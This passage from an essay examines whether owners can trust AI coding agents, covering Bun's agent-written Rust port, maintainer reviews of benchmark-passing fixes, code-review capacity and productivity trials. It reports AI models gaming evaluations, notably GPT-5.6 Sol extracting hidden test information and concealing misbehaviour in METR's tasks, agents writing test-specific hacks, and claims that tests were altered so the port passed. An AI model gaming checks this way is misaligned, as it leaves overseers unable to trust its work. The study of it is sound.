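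Once the program compiled and its basic commands ran, the agents turned to the test suite. On Linux it has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Within two days of the first CI run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed the tests were actually running, tried some commands by hand and merged about a million new lines. He says nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

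An outside customer would have paid about $165,000 for the model usage. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed a year to do the port by hand, though he adds that they would never have attempted it.

He also checked the work himself. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for problems, checked that the reviewers were catching real differences, and read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original. He doesn't say how much, but nobody can read a million lines closely in 11 days. The compiler, the agent reviewers and one expert's partial reading all caught mistakes too, so we can't tell from the port how much the tests contributed.

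### A bug the reviewers caught

One of the bugs involved closing a pipe, a channel between Bun and another program it has started. Bun closes pipes through libuv, a C library. The closing is asynchronous, so libuv accepts the request immediately but finishes a moment later. It then calls the function `on_pipe_close`, which frees the pipe's memory.

The agent's translation handed the pipe to libuv correctly. But in Rust, the variable `pipe` owned that memory, and Rust frees whatever a variable owns when the variable goes out of use, which happened here at the end of the same block. libuv was left holding the address of memory that Rust had already freed, and `on_pipe_close` would then free it a second time. The correction tells Rust to leave the memory alone:

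```diff
-    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
+    Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
```

The faulty line compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. A test could easily have passed too. Freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so a program with this mistake may work nearly every time. Another Claude found the mistake in review, with only the diff and an instruction to assume the code was wrong.

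### What got through

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all of which the team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them, with simplified names:

```
Zig:   assert(add_file(path) == expected_position)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected_position)
```

Each line adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the right place. Zig's version always adds the file. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets from release builds, so the version that users run never added the file. This broke live reloading in some projects that use React, although the debug build worked. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved them, as both agent reviewers apparently did.

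Another regression would have been easier to find by reading the code. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the port set the size of the list's storage blocks to 64. A comment marked that number as a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The value of 64 cut the maximum from 8.4 million file names to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit and crashed. The test suite evidently had no test that large, but anyone who read the comment would have known the work was unfinished.

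Sumner's other two examples are a crash on text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the extra byte, and a package called `oxfmt` that appeared on screen as `oxfmtr`. Nineteen regressions is few for a million lines, but that was the number known before the first stable release, when most users were still on the Zig version.

### Criticism and later releases

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why Bun's old code had so many bugs if its tests are good enough to justify merging a million unreviewed lines. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the question is fair.

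The compiler is part of the answer. Many of the old bugs were memory errors that appeared only in rare circumstances, such as when one operation closed something another was still using. Tests tend to miss these errors, but Rust's compiler rules out many of them before the program runs. The compiler doesn't check that the program does the right thing, so the port relied on much the same tests as before for that. It also protects less against memory errors in `unsafe` code, which made up about 4% of the Rust version in July. Most of those passages are single lines where Rust interacts with C or C++, and the pipe bug occurred at the same kind of boundary.

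AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering because of its procedure, including the guide, the trial run and the tests on every platform. The procedure was certainly far more careful than vibe coding, which answers the charge of recklessness but doesn't show how many faults remained.

Others doubted the tests themselves. In Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from the time of the merge, critics say some tests were altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement that no tests were skipped or deleted doesn't rule this out.

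Some reasons for changing a test are innocent. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of room. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file without an error. The test failed because the program had improved, and the suite couldn't pass until somebody changed the test or the program. But if agents may edit tests, a reviewer has to tell changes like this from ones that hide a fault.

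The day after the merge, a user reported that the new code failed a check with Miri, a tool that looks for operations whose results Rust doesn't define. Code with such operations may work today and fail after a routine compiler update. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR (2026)*, a critical blog post, notes that a bot wrote the fix and Claude reviewed it, and its author decided to stay on an old version. Bun's team has since added Miri to CI for a growing part of the code. The team also continuously feeds the parsers generated input, which had led to about 15 fixes by July.

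Bun's Rust port took 11 days to pass the tests, but the first stable release came 14 weeks later. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the release dates that the team announced and missed. In the month before he wrote, a bot called robobun had made 15,800 commits, compared with Sumner's 790, and more than 5,000 pull requests were open. The port doesn't account for all of the delay, since Bun's announcement (2026) of version 1.4 on 20 August also describes many new features and more than 2,900 fixed issues.

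The evidence from people running the Rust version is more favourable. Claude Code switched to it in June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Prisma, which runs other companies' software on Bun, had reported a memory leak in the Zig version. When a script reproduced the leak, the Zig version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while an early Rust build stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

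Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) describe two later releases, which fixed 202 and 166 issues. Those totals include faults of any age, so we can't use them to update the July count of 19. The port clearly produced a program that a great many people can use, but it is still uncertain how many faults it introduced.

### Why a port suits this method

As with SkyWalking's engine, the old program defined what the new one should do, down to the colour of its help text. When the guide didn't cover something, an agent could read the Zig version of the same function.

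The tests were also unusually suitable. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, the language Bun's users write, so the tests exercise the program from outside and don't depend on how it is implemented. Tests written in Zig would have called Zig functions that no longer existed, so agents would have had to translate them and might have carried the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

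The Pragmatic Engineer lists other conditions, including a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself.

Anthropic argues that code can be ported even if it has no test suite. When Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, ported a Python tool to TypeScript, he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing whatever broke. Claude wrote these tests for its own port, but their results could still be checked against the old program's output.

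Willison quotes Paul Dix, who thinks people underrate the port when they call it easy because the agents had something to compare against. Dix argues that if an owner can build a way to verify the work, agents can keep refining a complex program until it works. That may be true, but for most changes, building the verification is the hard part. For example, somebody had to decide what the default timeout in the old HTTP library should be before any test could cover it.

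### What maintainers made of passing code

Research on ordinary bug fixes is less encouraging. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent gets the old code and a description of the issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on its fix.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed the grader. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they would any pull request, and METR didn't tell them which ones came from a model.

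Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

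For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change fixed the issue but broke something else.
- The change didn't properly fix the issue.

The first reason may not bother an owner who, like Steinberger, tolerates code he would have written differently. The other two are failures that the tests should have caught. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but it also produced more fixes that passed the tests and, in the maintainers' view, didn't solve the problem.

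METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. When maintainers judged the work instead, it had the same chance only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

The study put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. However, the maintainers had to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and current models may well do better.

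The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted. Some of those rejections may be due to changing standards or the lack of CI during the review, but an owner who reads every line can't count on another competent reader reaching the same verdict.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail code that does what the user asked. Suppose the timeout test in the HTTP library required the exact message "timed out after 0.5 seconds". An agent that wrote "no reply within 0.5 seconds" instead would fail, even though nobody had specified the wording.

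OpenAI found this to be common among the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, two weeks before METR published its study, the company announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, summarises OpenAI's reasons as badly designed tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems during training and could pass by remembering the answers.

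OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. It reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the unaudited problems are sound. People had already checked the benchmark by hand to remove such tests.

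METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed change for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, where bad tests would be concentrated. METR's sample was also small and not randomly chosen.

In a working repository, a test like this wastes time and may also make the code worse, because an agent that has to make every test pass will change correct code until it satisfies the test. If the agent can edit the test instead, it has to judge whether the test or the code is wrong, which often depends on why somebody wrote the test years ago. So an owner who stops reading code may still have to read the test failures.

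### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. The empty functions in the Bun port satisfied the compiler this way, and the maintainer of SkyWalking found hacks that worked only for the case in the test.

METR (2026) met this problem on a larger scale in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test set contained more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

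METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

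The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimate in the middle row is so uncertain because excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

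OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. If anything, the report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it also mentions that the model concealed misbehaviour.

The last row of the table applies to an owner who checks only whether the tests pass. METR could use the first row because it also looked for cheating, and even that figure is too high if METR missed any. Cheating would also be easier in most repositories than in METR's setup, because the tests sit in the same folder as the code and the agent can open and change them.

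### When the agent writes its own tests

Honest tests can mislead too, if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. In the timeout example, the agent assumed that every request should give up after 30 seconds. Had the owner asked it to test the default as well, it might have written this:

```python
def test_default_timeout_is_30_seconds():
    assert default_timeout(get) == 30
```

The test passes, which shows that the code does what the agent intended, but the agent intended the wrong default. If anyone later corrected the default, the test would fail.

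A test is useful to the extent that faulty code fails it. In a hypothetical set of 100 changes by an agent, 80 are correct and pass any reasonable test. If independently written tests catch 16 of the 20 faulty changes, 84 changes pass and about 5% of those are faulty. If the agent's own tests catch only 6, because the other 14 faults come from misunderstandings that the tests share with the code, 94 changes pass and about 15% of those are faulty, though the owner sees passing tests in both cases.

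Defenders of free rein have several ways to make the tests more independent. The simplest is to write them before the code changes. Bun's suite existed years before the port, and Nakazawa has the agent show that a new test fails before it edits the code. An owner can also have CI reject any change to an existing test until a person approves it. The agent can still update a test like the one for nested files, but somebody has to look at the reason.

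A fixed test can still be weak, so Anthropic recommends running the suite on deliberately broken code to see whether it fails. The owner of the HTTP library could set the default timeout to 30 seconds and run the suite. It would pass, and the owner would find the gap before an agent made a mistake that the tests missed. Tools can make thousands of small changes like this automatically, but someone still has to decide which of the undetected ones matter.

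Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that works only for the tested cases. But GPT-5.6 Sol got information about tests that METR had hidden. To be safe, hidden tests should run after the agent has finished, on a machine it can't reach, and return little more than a pass or fail. However, an agent that can't see why it failed has much less to work with when it tries again. One compromise is to let it use most of the suite freely and keep a smaller set for the final check.

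The remaining reply is to use a separate reviewer, such as the one that found the pipe bug. Seeing only the diff helps the reviewer avoid the author's assumptions, but it also limits the reviewer to problems it can recognize from the diff and its own training. A model can learn how libuv closes a pipe from public sources, but no reviewer could have learned from the HTTP library's diff or from training that some users hold a request open for hours.

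## Can people review as much as agents write?

The owner of the HTTP library knew that some users had long-running requests, but remembered them only when he or she saw the number 30 in the diff. Reading diffs protects a codebase in this way only if the owner has time to read them properly.

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. That is no longer true when agents write the code, and people still read at the same speed.

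### Seconds per line

OpenAI's harness report gives a total of a million lines over about 1,500 pull requests, which works out to roughly 670 lines per pull request. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer's agents produced roughly 2,300 lines a day.

Review speed depends on the code and on what the reviewer is looking for, so it is easier to calculate how much time is available for each line. An engineer who spent eight hours a day only on review would have about 12 seconds per line. Two hours a day would allow three seconds, which is enough to read a line once but not to find out what else calls the function. At ten pull requests a day, the top of the range Lopopolo gave for January, even eight hours of review would allow only about four seconds per line.

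These figures are rough and could be too low or too high. The finished repository's size leaves out every line that agents wrote and later replaced, which a reviewer would also have had to read. But about a quarter of the million lines are documents and prompts, and without them the daily total is about 1,750 lines.

The calculation also assumes one reader per change, but many projects call for a colleague to read it as well. Agents' code may also take longer to read. TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion piece by a software company executive, cites a Sonar survey in which 38% of developers said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

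### A company that doubled its output

Agents at most companies write less than this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

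In April 2026 the average developer changed about 12,500 lines over 15 active days. That is roughly 820 lines a day, about a third of the OpenAI figure, and two hours of reading would allow nearly nine seconds per line. Reading everything would have been expensive but perhaps not impossible. The company handed much of the reviewing to software instead:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
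|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved without commenting | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing grew by only half. People commented on perhaps two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

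The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read the extra changes as carefully as the earlier ones, they would probably have found more to comment on, though an approval without comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

Pull requests that did get a proper review also took longer. In 2026, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from 63 before the volume rose. The company kept up by giving fewer changes a proper review.

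### What the revert rate can show

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

A team usually reverts a change when it causes obvious trouble soon after the merge and undoing it is easier than repairing it. The steady revert rate is therefore decent evidence that the extra code didn't cause many more sudden breakages. It is much weaker evidence about faults that take months to appear or that somebody repairs without a revert. If the thirty-second default had shipped, the team would probably have corrected one number, which wouldn't have changed the revert rate.

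The number of failures can also grow while their rate stays steady. At the levels of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also more likely, by nearly the same margin, to open a new feature. This suggests they were busier overall rather than cleaning up after the agent.

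The merge rate is even harder to interpret, since more lenient review would also raise it. The study had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain.

Osmani cites less reassuring figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, and 31% more pull requests merged with no review. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than other teams. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani points out, so its figures deserve some suspicion. But they don't contradict those of He and colleagues, who couldn't count incidents.

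He and colleagues call their result an upper bound because the company was an unusually good place to use AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. The 2.09 figure also includes growth that affected people at the company whether or not they used AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is 1.46 times.

The effect was smaller still in older repositories. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish statistically from no effect. The owner of a mature codebase may therefore have less extra code to review than these totals suggest, but may also gain less.

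### What people catch

Many agent-written changes get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular open-source repositories. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and judging from the paper's counts, a person took part in a recorded review of only about 16%. Some maintainers will have read changes without leaving a trace, so the true share reviewed by a person is higher.

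In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 68% of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by people were merged, compared with 45% of those reviewed only by agents. But maintainers may choose to spend their time on the more promising changes, so this doesn't show that their comments raised the merge rate.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Chenyang Yang, He and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the problems raised in code review concerned maintainability rather than faulty behaviour. When they compared people with agents, people were considerably better at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

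This weakens the case for reading every line to find bugs, at least when a good agent reviewer is available. It supports Edward Yang's argument, which depended more on decisions that are hard to reverse.

Osmani notes that reading one another's diffs also used to teach teams how their system fitted together, without anyone planning it. An agent reviewer can find the bug in a colleague's change, but the rest of the team learns nothing from the change unless somebody reads it. Osmani says this hardly matters for an owner working alone on a new project. On a twenty-year-old program with five maintainers, this loss of knowledge may be the main harm from merging a change unread.

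### Approving out of habit

The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company resemble how people answer an agent's requests to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure that Anthropic gave in August 2026 is more recent.

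Many users also set the agent to ask for approval less often. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

People delegate more as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on a February 2026 Anthropic usage study, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though people who disliked working that way may have stopped using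 Claude Code before their 750th session.

Routine approval is weak supervision because nearly every request is harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 999 times and has no reason to look harder at the next request. Each request also shows only one command, often without the context needed to see that it is a bad idea. Someone who interrupts the agent has at least noticed a particular problem, but they have to be watching, so interruption doesn't help when an agent works overnight.

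A careful person can still do better than the automatic check. An early version of auto mode's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic concedes that for someone who actually examines every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

We can't infer from these figures how often people approve faulty code, because they concern commands, whereas a reviewer with a diff can see the whole change and take as long as necessary. But code review may become more like command approval as agents improve, because after forty good diffs in a row, it's harder to read the next one as though it might be faulty.

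### Keeping changes small

Defenders of supervised editing can reply that nobody has to let agents write more than people can read. GitHub's *The executive's guide* recommends keeping changes small so that pull requests can be reviewed effectively. Earlier research supports this advice, since human reviewers' comments were less often useful on larger changes. Yang and colleagues found that agent reviewers were also significantly less likely to spot a known bug in larger diffs.

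At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is still short enough to read properly. The problem was the number of pull requests. Splitting 2,300 lines into forty pull requests makes each one easier to understand, but the owner still has to read all 2,300 lines.

To reduce the amount of code to review, the owner can ask for minimal edits, turn down features that aren't worth maintaining, or make the agent wait. Karpathy's routine does the last of these, so the agent can go only as fast as the owner reads. People give agents free rein largely to avoid that limit.

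An owner who refuses much of the extra code that agents write may lose less than the line counts suggest. Osmani cites GitClear data in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users. After GitClear adjusted for real productivity, they produced only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. Some of that 12% may come from stronger developers being more likely to use AI every day. If these figures are roughly right, much of the extra code adds little.

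### How much agent reviewers find

The other reply is that agents can do most of the reading and show a person only what matters. Osmani, for example, has Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of incoming pull requests to his open-source projects. How well this works depends on how many faults the agent finds and how many of its warnings are worth reading.

Yang and colleagues built the CRBugBench benchmark to measure the first of these. They collected bugs from the histories of 98 established open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found and fixed later. For each bug, the researchers gave an agent the change that introduced it and the repository as it stood at the time, without saying that there was a bug to find. The agent could search and run the code, and had to list its findings in order of severity. Three models then judged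 whether any of the top five findings described the known bug.

| Reviewing model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found later | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |

The middle column of percentages is the most relevant to an owner who already reads every change. Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, for about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the best rate was little more than half as high. An owner who relies on supervised editing has strong reason to add such a reviewer.

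In the first column, Claude Opus 5 missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, which is a reason not to drop human review altogether. Together, people and the model caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. Both totals depend on the benchmark's even split between the two kinds of bug, and a project with more careful reviewers would have a different mix.

Agents did worse in a mature corporate setting. Yang and colleagues also tested them on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company, and performance fell by as much as 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 23% in the company's code. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files or running the program. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the fall, so something else about the company's code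 also made it harder.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower catch rates in *CR-Bench-v2*. The best systems they tested found only about a third of the known bugs in 174 changes from open-source Python projects. Most of the gap seems to come from their use of older models and of bugs that had all survived until after the merge. GPT-5-mini, tested in both studies, found about a third of such bugs in each.

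### False alarms and filtering

Pereira and colleagues also measured how many of the comments were useful. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, had 78% of its comments judged useful but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. "Useful" included sensible style advice, so a team could be pleased with nearly every comment while the tool missed most of the serious faults.

False alarms seem to be more common elsewhere. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* looked at 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. For 12 of the 13 review agents, on average less than 60% of the output was signal rather than noise. These failed pull requests may have attracted worse comments, so the share of signal across all changes could be higher.

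Even accurate findings take time to read. Claude Opus 5's reviews averaged about 1,200 words, so a developer with 44 pull requests a month, as at He and colleagues' company, would receive over 50,000 words of review each month. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a third as much and found fewer bugs. Teams can pass the comments straight to another agent to fix, as the OpenAI team does, but this has risks. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), adding a reviewing agent and a fixing agent to one that wrote code didn't significantly improve the average score on a set of Python tasks. The reviewers raised legitimate issues, and the company's account suggests that the problem was weaker agents trying to act on them.

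An agent reviewer is therefore more reliable for pointing out additional lines worth reading than for deciding what a person can skip. A change it doesn't flag is more likely to be sound, but with catch rates like these, the owner of a payment system would still want to read it.

### Blind spots the author and reviewer share

All these catch rates may overstate how well a model reviews its own code. The changes in CRBugBench go back to 2015, so people must have written most of the bugs. The bugs in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark also come from the histories of established projects. Neither benchmark measures how often a model catches mistakes made by another copy of itself. If a model misunderstands how a library behaves because of its training, a reviewer with the same training is likely to misunderstand it too.

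Adding reviewers doesn't solve this by itself. If three reviewers each caught 70% of bugs independently, together they would catch about 97%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, arrangements with several agents improved detection by only 4.7%, at more than five times the cost. Combining several reviews into one short list may have lost some findings, but the small gain would also make sense if agents tend to miss the same bugs. Prompting a single agent to explore more did slightly better and added only 10% to the cost.

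Using a different company's model as the reviewer, as the SkyWalking maintainer did, should help catch mistakes that come from one model's training. It helps less when the reviewer trusts the explanations of the agent that wrote the code. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments, and an agent that has misunderstood its task will write both without intending to mislead. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in auto mode by removing Claude's explanations from the classifier's input so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. Including them made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went too far. A team could likewise give its code reviewer the owner's original request and the diff, without the coding agent's account of what it did.

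## Does step-by-step use save the owner time?

The owner of the HTTP library used four prompts to get three lines of code and might have written them faster by hand. METR has run two randomised trials that offer evidence on whether this is typical.

### Experienced maintainers in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the repositories were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years.

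Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they chose their own tools, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for after they opened the pull request.

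Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression that allows for how long each task looked beforehand:

```
log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)
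```

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a b of about 0.17. Without this adjustment the difference was 34%, because the coin flips put slightly longer tasks in the AI group.

Most of the developers used AI in a way that resembled supervised editing. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. They accepted Cursor's code less than 44% of the time. The trial is therefore a fair comparison between closely supervising early 2025 AI tools and writing code by hand.

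### Where the time went

The researchers labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. On tasks with AI, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also had to write prompts. They were idle somewhat more of the time than on tasks without AI, and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

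If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Skipping the review would remove over half of the slowdown, but the task would still take 108 minutes, even if no mistakes got through. This is a rough calculation, since the shares come from 44 recordings and the 19% from the whole trial.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

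- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it was slowing them down.
- They knew their repositories very well, which left AI less to add.
- The repositories were large and complex. One developer complained that the AI made odd changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers often spent time testing or fixing code that they then threw away.
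- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay for backwards compatibility, but found this kind of thing very hard to convey to the model.

Familiarity with the task matters most for an owner deciding when to use an agent. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers already knew well. One developer, trying Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody makes a commit) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish differences between kinds of task, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

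Willison suspected that the developers were slow because they were still learning the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, and the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But up to 50 hours, more experience made no clear difference. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found a speed-up among developers who had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. One developer's result can't show whether experience explains the speed-up, and that developer may also have become slower at working without AI.

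### A participant's experience with jsdom

One of the 16 developers maintains jsdom, which reimplements much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. This developer took over the project in 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. For the trial, they did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends.

The agent was surprisingly bad at matching the existing code. When asked to write tests, it didn't follow simple conventions, such as linking to the bug each test covered, that it could have copied from tests in neighbouring folders. The maintainer kept checking its work and refining the prompt. Eventually the agent would produce three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but then it would go wrong again and need a new session.

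It also had trouble turning web standards into code, apparently because the models relied on older versions in their training data. Gemini kept adding a numeric constant that isn't in the current standard, and produced long arguments for it when challenged.

Two of the tasks with AI took more than four hours each, though the maintainer had estimated thirty minutes for one and an hour for the other. The maintainer gives this little weight, because both groups had bad estimates and nobody knows how long those two tasks would have taken by hand. Repetitive work was more fun with the agent than by hand, which may help explain why a slower method felt faster.

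The maintainer hadn't written an instruction file for jsdom because nine tasks seemed too few to justify the effort. An owner who uses an agent every day could use the same file for hundreds of tasks. The maintainer now thinks it's better to write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run an agent on each at the same time, and review one agent's code while the others work. The maintainer would still have to read all the code, but would avoid most of the waiting.

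### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial included 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some newer and smaller ones.

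| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means developers finished sooner with AI. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

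The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without it, so METR presumably lost many of the people who expected AI to help them most.

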